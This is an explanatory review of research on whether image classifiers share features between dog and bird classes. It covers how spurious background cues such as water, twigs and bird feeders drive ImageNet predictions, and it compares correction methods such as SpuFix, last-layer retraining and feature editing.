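Dogs and birds are easier to separate than dogs and cats. Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small network to tell the 59 bird classes from 63 breeds of hunting dog, a task called DogBird. The network reached 95% accuracy with only about 82 photographs per original class, while always answering "dog" would be right about half the time.

The network must therefore have learned a few group-level features that work for almost every breed and almost every bird. Legs, fur, feathers and beaks are obvious candidates. So is a background of sky or water, since nothing in the task prevents the network from using it.

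The 95% result shows that a network needs little information about breeds or species to tell dogs from birds. By the reasoning of Hong and colleagues, a network trained only on DogBird would have weak features for individual breeds, because features shared across breeds or species are enough to classify nearly every photograph. The result does not show that dogs and birds have no features in common, because a shared feature such as an eye does not help separate the two groups. The network could also have built its snout and beak features from the same edge and curve detectors in its early layers.

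A useful test would measure how well this network's activations separate the 63 breeds and the 59 kinds of bird. ImageNet provides the original labels for all the images, so the test would need no new data. It would also avoid the main weakness of the 127-label experiment, where dogs are only a small part of the average.

### Where people look when they name a breed

An eye-movement experiment seems at first to show dog features carrying over to birds. In *Top-Down Saliency Detection Driven by Visual Classification*, Murabito, Spampinato and colleagues (2017) taught 12 people to recognise dog breeds and recorded where they looked while naming the breed in a photograph. Each picture started blurred and became sharper every half second until the person recognised the dog, which took 2.6 seconds on average. They collected eye movements for 9,861 photographs from Stanford Dogs, covering all 120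 classes.

They used these recordings to train SalClassNet, which consists of two networks:

1. The first network looks at a photograph and produces a saliency map, a 10 × 10 grid that marks the regions a person would look at to name the breed.

2. The second network receives the photograph together with the map, as if the map were a fourth colour channel, and names the class.

The researchers trained both networks together, using a loss that penalised both wrong answers and differences between the map and the recorded eye movements. This moved the maps away from whatever was eye-catching in the scene and towards the parts that help identify the dog.

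The maps improved classification on Stanford Dogs, on CUB's 200 bird species and on a collection of 102 kinds of flower. Something learned with dogs therefore helped with birds, but it was probably not a feature of dogs. Each cell of the grid covers about 30 × 30 pixels of the photograph, which is fine enough to show where a head is but too coarse to show its details. Flowers have no heads, so the improvement on flowers makes it doubtful that the maps help even by pointing out heads. They may simply give the second network the object's location.

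A further complication is that both of SalClassNet's networks may have learned from birds before they learned from eye movements on dogs. Murabito and colleagues built the first network from 13 layers of VGG-19 and took most of the second network's starting weights from a trained version of Inception. If they used the standard trained versions of both, those had been trained on ImageNet, which includes birds and at least one flower, the daisy.

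This means that the network's ability to recognise birds can't be attributed to training on dogs. It doesn't explain the improvement, because an Inception network without saliency maps would have had the same advantage. A cleaner test would be to train a network from random weights on dogs alone, freeze its features, fit only a new final layer for the birds, and compare it with a network trained in the same way on, say, furniture. If the dog features did better, that would be evidence that dogs and birds share something that furniture lacks.

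### What other classes contribute

Huh and colleagues came closer to such a test by training AlexNet on ImageNet without any class that also appears in PASCAL VOC. In PASCAL VOC, a network has to find and name 20 kinds of objects in photographs, including dogs and birds. The researchers removed 229 ImageNet classes, most of which must have been dog breeds and birds. After further training on PASCAL's photographs, the network scored 57.8, compared with 58.3 for one trained on all of ImageNet. A network first trained on pictures of places scored 53.8, and one that started from random weights scored 41.3.

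A network can therefore learn most of what it needs for PASCAL from classes that are neither dogs nor birds. The score is an average over 20 kinds of object, so the scores for dogs and birds may have dropped by more than half a point. The network could also have learned about dogs and birds from PASCAL itself during the further training. Even so, many of the features that a classifier uses to recognize a dog or a bird are probably general, and it could have learned them from images of bears, lizards or sofas.

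In a related experiment, Huh and colleagues tested whether adding classes helps a network with the ones it already has. They divided ImageNet's classes into two parts, trained one network on a single part and another on all the classes, and then tested both on that part. They did this with a random split, which put dog breeds in both parts, and with a split that kept related classes together, which put nearly all the living things in one part and the artifacts in the other.

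| Classes tested | Trained on these classes only (%) | Trained on all, then last layer refitted (%) | Trained on all, then every layer adjusted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random part A | 60.6 | 63.2 | 61.3 |
| Random part B | 60.5 | 64.0 | 62.7 |
| Mostly artifacts | 53.2 | 52.0 | 52.1 |
| Mostly living things | 64.3 | 63.3 | 64.1 |

Accuracy rose by up to 3.5 points when the added classes included close relatives, and fell slightly when they were unrelated. Huh and colleagues give the example that training on poodles can help a network recognise huskies. The gain is good evidence that similar classes share features, because photographs of one class improved the network's performance on another. For living things, the drop was only 0.2 to 1 point and might not recur in repeated training runs, but adding hundreds of artifacts clearly produced no gain.

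Dogs and birds were on the same side of the second division, so it can't show whether training on one improves accuracy on the other. One could easily adapt the experiment by training one network on the dog breeds alone, another on dogs and birds, and a third on dogs and an equal number of artifacts, then comparing their accuracy on dogs.

Features that separate breeds seem less useful outside their own group. Nguyen and Kornblith compared networks trained on the original ImageNet classes with networks trained on the merged groups, and clustered photographs from four other collections. Training on the original classes improved the clusters considerably for Oxford Pets, which has 37 breeds of dog and cat, but only slightly for flowers, car models and aerial views of land. Oxford Pets shares 25 of its classes with ImageNet, so some of the benefit must come from breeds that the networks had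 already learned by name. But the set with 17 groups of living things contains only four dog breeds and four kinds of cat. If the improvement with that set extended to the other pets, the networks must have learned something from a few breeds that applies to many. None of the four collections consists of birds. Running the same comparison on CUB would show whether learning to separate dog breeds helps a network separate bird species.

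## Background cues in bird and dog classes

Two classes can share a feature because the animals look alike or because people photograph them in similar places. Many small birds perch on twigs and many dogs stand on lawns, so a network can learn to associate twigs with birds and grass with dogs. When classes share such a spurious cue, it causes fewer mistakes of some kinds and more of others.

### Which mistakes a shared cue can cause

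A cue that adds the same amount to every bird species' score can cause the network to classify an image without a bird as a bird, but it can't change which of two species scores higher, because its contributions cancel. A cue tied to one species can change which scores higher.

Suppose a network receives a photograph of an empty lawn and, without the grass, would give each of the 1,000 classes a probability of 0.1%. If grass adds 2 to the logit of all 118 dog breeds, their total probability rises from 12% to 50%, but each breed gets only 0.4%. A cue that adds 7 to the logit of a single class would give that class 52%. A researcher who checks whether a cue makes the network predict one particular class would notice the single-class cue but miss the effect of the grass, although both shift a lot of probability to objects that aren't in the photograph.

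*Spurious Features Everywhere* calls a cue harmful if it triggers the decision for a class by itself, and distinguishes two ways this can happen. In a "spurious class extension", the network applies a label to photographs that show only the cue, such as "hummingbird" for a bird feeder. In a "spurious shared feature", two classes both appear with the cue, but one does so more often, and the network applies its label to photographs of the other. For example, jets of water appear more often with fireboats than with fountains in ImageNet, and networks label many fountains "fireboat". Sharing a cue therefore protects look-alike classes from confusion only if the cue counts about equally for both.

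### Labelling units as core or spurious

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, asked people to judge whether a unit responds to the object that a class names or to something else. They used the 2,048 units that feed the final layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The procedure was as follows:

1. For each class, they averaged every unit's activation over the training photographs that the network assigned to the class. They multiplied this average by the unit's weight for the class, which gives the unit's average contribution to the logit.

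2. They kept the five units with the largest contributions.

3. For each of these units, they took the five photographs that activated it most. They added heat maps showing where the unit was active, and altered versions of the photographs that exaggerated whatever it responded to.

4. Five crowd workers decided whether the unit focused on the main object, a separate object or the background. The unit counted as core for the class if most of them chose the main object, and as spurious if most chose a separate object or the background.

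A unit listed for two classes is active and has a positive weight for both, so it passes two of the three tests of sharing. The heat maps also help with a problem in Wong and colleagues' crowd-worker study. Photographs of two corgi breeds would have several things in common, and workers could not tell which of those things the unit responded to.

Workers' answers depended on how the question defined a spurious feature. Singla and Feizi first defined it as one that a person could remove without changing the label. Workers then marked limbs as spurious for "dog", since a dog is recognisable without them. The final version asked whether the feature was part of the object.

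The study covered 232 classes, mostly ones that networks classified very accurately or very inaccurately. Workers labelled 160 of the 1,160 class-unit pairs as spurious, and 93 classes had at least one such pair. Moayeri and colleagues extended the work to all 1,000 classes and found that 630 of the 5,000 pairs (12.6%), across 357 classes, were spurious. In a separate check, workers judged whether a pair's heat maps stayed on the same thing across the fifth of the class's photographs that most activated the unit. They confirmed this for 95% of the pairs.

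Individual labels are less certain than these totals. Workers voted three to two that a unit that seems to respond to mountains is spurious for the Alpine ibex. For the class "groom", four units had nearly the same top photographs, but workers labelled three of them spurious and one core.

### One unit for several animals

Some units are spurious for several quite different animals. In Singla and Feizi's examples, unit 925 is spurious for the drake (a male duck), black swan, American coot, red-breasted merganser and hippopotamus. It probably responds to water, which Singla and Feizi cite as a spurious cue for the drake. Unit 1541 responds to tree branches and is spurious for both the junco, a small songbird, and the titi, a monkey. Unit 371 is spurious for two finches, the brambling and the house finch.

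Bird classes thus share background features with each other and with some mammals. None of these examples is a dog, but water and branches are not limited to bird images. A unit that responds to water could also be active for a retriever in a lake.

In the same catalogue, unit 1339 is a core feature for both the drake and the jacamar, a slender tropical bird with a long bill. The two look little alike, so this is useful evidence that ImageNet networks recognise different kinds of bird partly by shared features of the birds themselves.

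A unit can also be core for one class and spurious for another. Moayeri and colleagues give the example of unit 595, which responds to flowers and is core for the daisy but spurious for the monarch butterfly. Of the spurious features they found, 63.8% are core for some other class.

The examples in both papers pair an animal with a plant or a place, or one object with another. Two animals would have to appear together often in photographs for a unit to be core for one and spurious for the other. For example, a unit for ducks could be core for the drake and spurious for a retriever often shown carrying a duck, but neither paper presents such a case for dogs and birds.

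A spurious cue can lower accuracy when it belongs to another class. Networks were on average 54 percentage points less accurate on photographs of car wheels that strongly showed the car's body, a spurious cue, than on those that hardly showed it. Moayeri and colleagues found that spurious cues lowered accuracy in 15.7% of the classes they studied, often because the photographs had wrong labels or contained several objects. A wide lake could likewise lower accuracy on photographs of ducks, because ImageNet also has a "lakeside" class.

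### How much do birds depend on their surroundings?

To test whether networks rely on these features, Singla and Feizi added random noise to parts of photographs:

altered image = x + σ(z × m)

Here x is the original image, z is random noise, m is the unit's heat map, with values from 0 to 1, and σ sets the noise strength. The noise is strongest where the unit is most active. For each class and unit, they altered the 65 training photographs that activated the unit most and measured how much an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy fell.

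In 34 classes, noise on some spurious feature reduced accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature did. Singla and Feizi illustrate 15 of these classes, of which eight are birds and none are dogs.

The spurious regions are usually larger, so noise of the same strength changes the image more in total. The researchers repeated the test with stronger noise on the bird, which made the total change about equal. The table compares the two versions. The drake class has several units of each kind, so the table shows one pair whose totals match closely.

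| Bird class | Accuracy lost with noise on the surroundings (points) | With equally strong noise on the bird (points) | With about the same total noise on the bird (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 46.2 | 4.6 | 16.9 |
| Brambling | 33.8 | 1.5 | 21.5 |
| Oystercatcher | 21.5 | 1.5 | 12.3 |
| Ostrich | 20.0 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| Bulbul | 27.7 | 4.6 | 29.2 |
| Coucal | 27.7 | 0.0 | 41.5 |
| Jacamar | 21.5 | 0.0 | 38.5 |
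| House finch | 24.6 | 3.1 | 60.0 |

When the noise is equally strong, the surroundings seem to matter far more than the bird in every class. When the total noise is about the same, this remains true for the drake, brambling, oystercatcher and ostrich, but the bird matters more for the coucal, jacamar and house finch. Singla and Feizi describe the trends in the two versions as similar, which is more accurate for the drake than for the house finch.

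Neither version is entirely fair, because the regions differ in size. Noise of equal strength damages the larger region more, and noise of equal total size is much more intense on the smaller one. The heat maps are also approximate, so some of the noise meant for the surroundings may fall on the bird.

Classes that share a spurious unit can depend on it to different degrees. Noise on the regions that activate unit 925 lowered accuracy by 42 points for the drake and 28 for the hippopotamus, but by only 3 to 5 for the coot, merganser and black swan. If water raises the score for "drake" more than the score for "merganser", a wide stretch of water could shift the prediction towards "drake".

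Moayeri and colleagues avoided artificial noise by comparing real photographs. For every photograph of a class, they computed a score called spuriosity:

spuriosity = average over the class's spurious units of (activation − class mean) / class standard deviation

A photograph of a duck on open water would score high for background cues, and one of a duck on a lawn would score low. Across 357 classes, all 89 models tested were 10 to 30 points less accurate on the ten validation photographs with the lowest scores in each class than on the ten with the highest.

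The variance of this gap was about three times as large between classes as between models. Models also tended to have large gaps for the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that the training photographs influence this kind of bias far more than the network's design does. The agreement between models supports this conclusion, but nearly all the models learned from ImageNet, so the study varied the networks much more than the data.

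Photographs without the usual cue may also be harder to classify for other reasons. A duck away from water might be asleep, half hidden or unusually far from the camera. The background therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

### The hummingbird and the feeder

Averaging a unit's contribution over a class can miss a cue that appears in only some of the class's photographs. *Spurious Features Everywhere* looks for such cues by applying principal component analysis to one class at a time. This standard method finds the directions in which data vary most.

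For a photograph x and a class k, let ψ(x) be the list of every unit's contribution to the logit, which is its activation multiplied by its weight for the class. Let ψ̄ be the average of these lists over the class's training photographs. The analysis produces a set of directions v_1, v_2 and so on, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The amount that direction l adds to the logit is

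α_l(x) = (sum of the entries of v_l) × (v_l · (ψ(x) − ψ̄))

Adding up all these amounts, plus a constant, gives back the original logit exactly.

Suppose two units respond to parts of a bird feeder and contribute 2 and 1 on average to the hummingbird logit. In a photograph with a large feeder, they contribute 3 and 2, so the difference from the average is (1, 1). If the direction is (0.71, 0.71), its entries sum to 1.41 and its dot product with the difference is also 1.41. Multiplying these two values gives an α of 2, so the feeder has raised the logit by 2 compared with an average hummingbird photograph. If the units contribute 1.5 and 0.5 in a photograph without a feeder, α is −1.

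To find out what a direction represents, the researchers started with a plain grey image and altered it to maximize α. They kept the ten directions per class whose images gave the class the highest probability. A person then examined these images alongside heat maps and the five training photographs with the largest α. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained in 230 classes.

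One of the hummingbird class's directions produced an image of a feeder with no bird. A feeder was visible in 15% of the class's training photographs and partly visible in another 15%. These photographs were enough for the network to learn to associate feeders with hummingbirds.

The researchers then looked for real photographs that contained only the cue. They sorted 9 million web images by α and examined the top 625 that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had labelled "hummingbird". Of these, 77 contained no hummingbird, but three ordinary networks also labelled them "hummingbird". Many of these images showed red flowers, which parts of a feeder imitate, so the researchers also searched Flickr for feeders. Two of their examples show bees on a feeder, and the networks labelled both "hummingbird" even though ImageNet has a class for bees.

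This search selects photographs that fool the networks, so it can show that a cue is sufficient to cause a mistake, but not how often it does. For a fairer check, the researchers collected ten photographs of feeders without using any network to choose them. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 labelled six of them "hummingbird".

Twigs were the background cue for the indigo bunting, a small blue songbird. All four networks applied the label "indigo bunting" to some pictures that showed twigs but no bunting. Across ten such examples, the adversarially trained network gave "indigo bunting" an average probability of 41%, compared with 88% for "hummingbird" in the ten examples for that class.

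The difference would fit if many birds share the twig cue and few share the feeder. Twigs would raise the scores of many species at once, leaving less probability for any one of them. But twigs can't count equally for all birds, because that wouldn't explain why the networks agree on the bunting. The examples are hand-picked, so a better test would measure how the remaining 59% of the probability is divided between other birds and non-bird classes.

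### Are birds more affected than dogs?

The researchers also built Spurious ImageNet, a test set of photographs that show a class's cue but not the object itself, with 75 images for each of 100 classes. Seven of the classes are birds and none are dog breeds, whereas a random selection of 100 ImageNet classes would include about six birds and 12 dogs.

| Bird class | Cue shown without the bird |
|---|---|
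| Hummingbird | Red feeder or flowers |
| Indigo bunting | Twigs |
| Black grouse | Open grassland or twigs |
| Ruffed grouse | Twigs or snow |
| Ptarmigan | Snow |
| Sulphur-crested cockatoo | Branches |
| Coucal | Branches or bushes |

The catalogue based on single units lists a spurious feature for only one of these seven birds, the coucal, so it probably misses many background cues.

The researchers applied their method to the ResNet-50 that Singla and Feizi had used. For the English foxhound, two of the top five directions responded to a white fence, while none of the top five single units did. The foxhound is not among the 100 test classes in Spurious ImageNet, so the dataset can't be used to test whether a white fence alone is enough to make a network predict "English foxhound".

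On this evidence, background cues specific to one class are more common among birds than among dogs. That makes sense, because a ptarmigan and a cockatoo live in very different places, while owners photograph most dog breeds in the same kinds of houses and gardens.

However, dogs may be more affected than these counts suggest. Spurious ImageNet tests whether a cue triggers a single class, so it would tend to miss a lawn that raises the probability of all 118 breeds equally. The researchers also chose the 100 classes from a set of 230, and the absence of dogs could partly reflect that choice. To compare the groups fairly, one could show a network empty lawns, kennels, branches and ponds, then compare the total probability of the dog classes with that of the bird classes.

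### Correcting one class at a time

Once researchers know which directions are spurious for a class, they can remove their effect without retraining the network. The correction in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, called SpuFix, is

corrected logit_k = logit_k − Σ_l max(α_l, 0)

where the sum covers the spurious directions of class k. In the feeder example, it subtracts 2 from the hummingbird's logit when the feeder is large and nothing when α is −1. The researchers also adapted the method to other networks by finding the direction in each one that best tracks α.

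The score is the chance that a real photograph of a class gets a higher probability for that class than a cue-only photograph does. A network that ignored the cues should score 1.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy before (%) | After (%) | Separation score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 57.4 | 56.8 | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8 | 84.8 | 0.803 | 0.819 |
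| ViT-B | 81.1 | 81.1 | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1 | 87.1 | 0.882 | 0.907 |

SpuFix helped most in the network used to find the cues. For ViT-B, pretraining on the full ImageNet database before training on the usual 1,000 classes had a larger effect, giving a score of 0.917 without any correction. The full database has a label for bird feeders, so a network can learn to distinguish feeders from hummingbirds.

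A network can score high on a class and still mislabel many images. One network scored 0.93 on the class "quill" but gave that label to more than 70% of the photographs that showed only handwriting.

On the ten feeder photographs chosen without a network, SpuFix reduced "hummingbird" predictions from six to three. The three that changed became "red wine", "lipstick" and "vase". None became another bird, which suggests that the classifier had treated the feeder as evidence for hummingbirds in particular rather than for birds in general.

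Correcting a shared cue in only one class could cause new errors. Suppose an image shows an indigo bunting among twigs, the twigs add 2 to the logits of both the bunting and the junco, and the bunting's logit is higher by 1. If SpuFix removes the twigs' contribution from the bunting's logit only, the junco's logit becomes higher by 1 and the network misclassifies the image. To avoid this, the researchers would have to find and correct the cue in every class that uses it.

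The published results don't measure such confusion between similar species. Overall accuracy hardly changed in most networks, but a change of 0.1 percentage points is 50 validation photographs, as many as the validation set has for the indigo bunting. Improvements in some classes could also hide losses in others.

### Retraining the final layer

Moayeri and colleagues instead retrained the final layers of five networks on photographs in which the cues are weak. They cite Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson for the idea that a network's existing features are good enough to classify such photographs. For each of the 357 classes with a spurious feature, they used the 100 training photographs with the lowest spuriosity. They stopped retraining when the accuracy gap between high-spuriosity and low-spuriosity photographs fell below 5 points.

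This reduced the gap by 10 to 20 points but lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on random photographs of the same classes did not close the gap, so the reduction came from the choice of photographs.

The accuracy loss is 500 to 1,500 additional errors on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. The averages don't show how many are confusions between similar species, but some probably are, because the usual training rule lowers a wrong class's weights in proportion to the probability the network assigns that class. If the house finch is among the 357 classes and a similar finch is not, every retraining photograph of a house finch lowers the other finch's weights on the features they share, and there are no photographs of the other finch to raise them again.

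Waterbirds, a common benchmark for removing background cues, can't detect this kind of side effect. Its training photographs usually show each kind of bird against a matching background, but it has only two labels, waterbird and landbird. A network could therefore confuse every gull with every tern and still get a perfect score.

Moayeri and colleagues used Waterbirds to find features rather than to test their repair. They kept the features of an adversarially trained ImageNet network and fitted a new final layer for the dataset's two labels. Some of the important units responded only to the background, and others to long, curved necks or brightly coloured feathers. These traits help identify many species, so features learned on ImageNet can carry over to new bird tasks along with background cues.

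### Editing features inside the network

A more recent approach changes features before they reach the final layer. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of three Vision Transformers, including one trained on ImageNet's labels. They examined about 6,600 features by hand. One feature in the ImageNet model responds to the foreheads of various animals, so it is a good candidate for a core feature that many animal classes share.

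Kim and colleagues then traced how features in one layer affect those in the next and kept the most important features as a circuit for each decision. For the ImageNet model, these circuits preserved 94% of the class's score on average over different circuit sizes, compared with 61% for circuits made of single units. A person can inspect such a circuit, find a feature that responds to the background and edit it. Kim and colleagues present this as a way to reduce spurious correlations in ImageNet classifiers.

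Editing inside the network has different risks from SpuFix. Removing a water feature everywhere would take the same cue from drakes, coots and mergansers, so no species would be disadvantaged by being the only one corrected. But it would also remove evidence for "lakeside", where water is a core feature. This conflict is likely to be common, since nearly two thirds of the spurious features in the catalogue are core for another class.

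An edit aimed at one class, such as a type of weapon or a breed of corgi, may also change how the network treats classes that look similar. When Żukowska and colleagues suppressed the circuits for three weapon classes in OpenCLIP, each suppression had nearly the same effect on danger-related errors.

Kim and colleagues' measure for evaluating circuits would not reveal this. It is the logit of the target class minus the average logit of all classes. If an edit raised the logit of one similar species by 5, the average over 1,000 classes would rise by only 0.005, even though the network might now misclassify the bird. Counting confusions between similar species before and after an edit would be a much more sensitive test.
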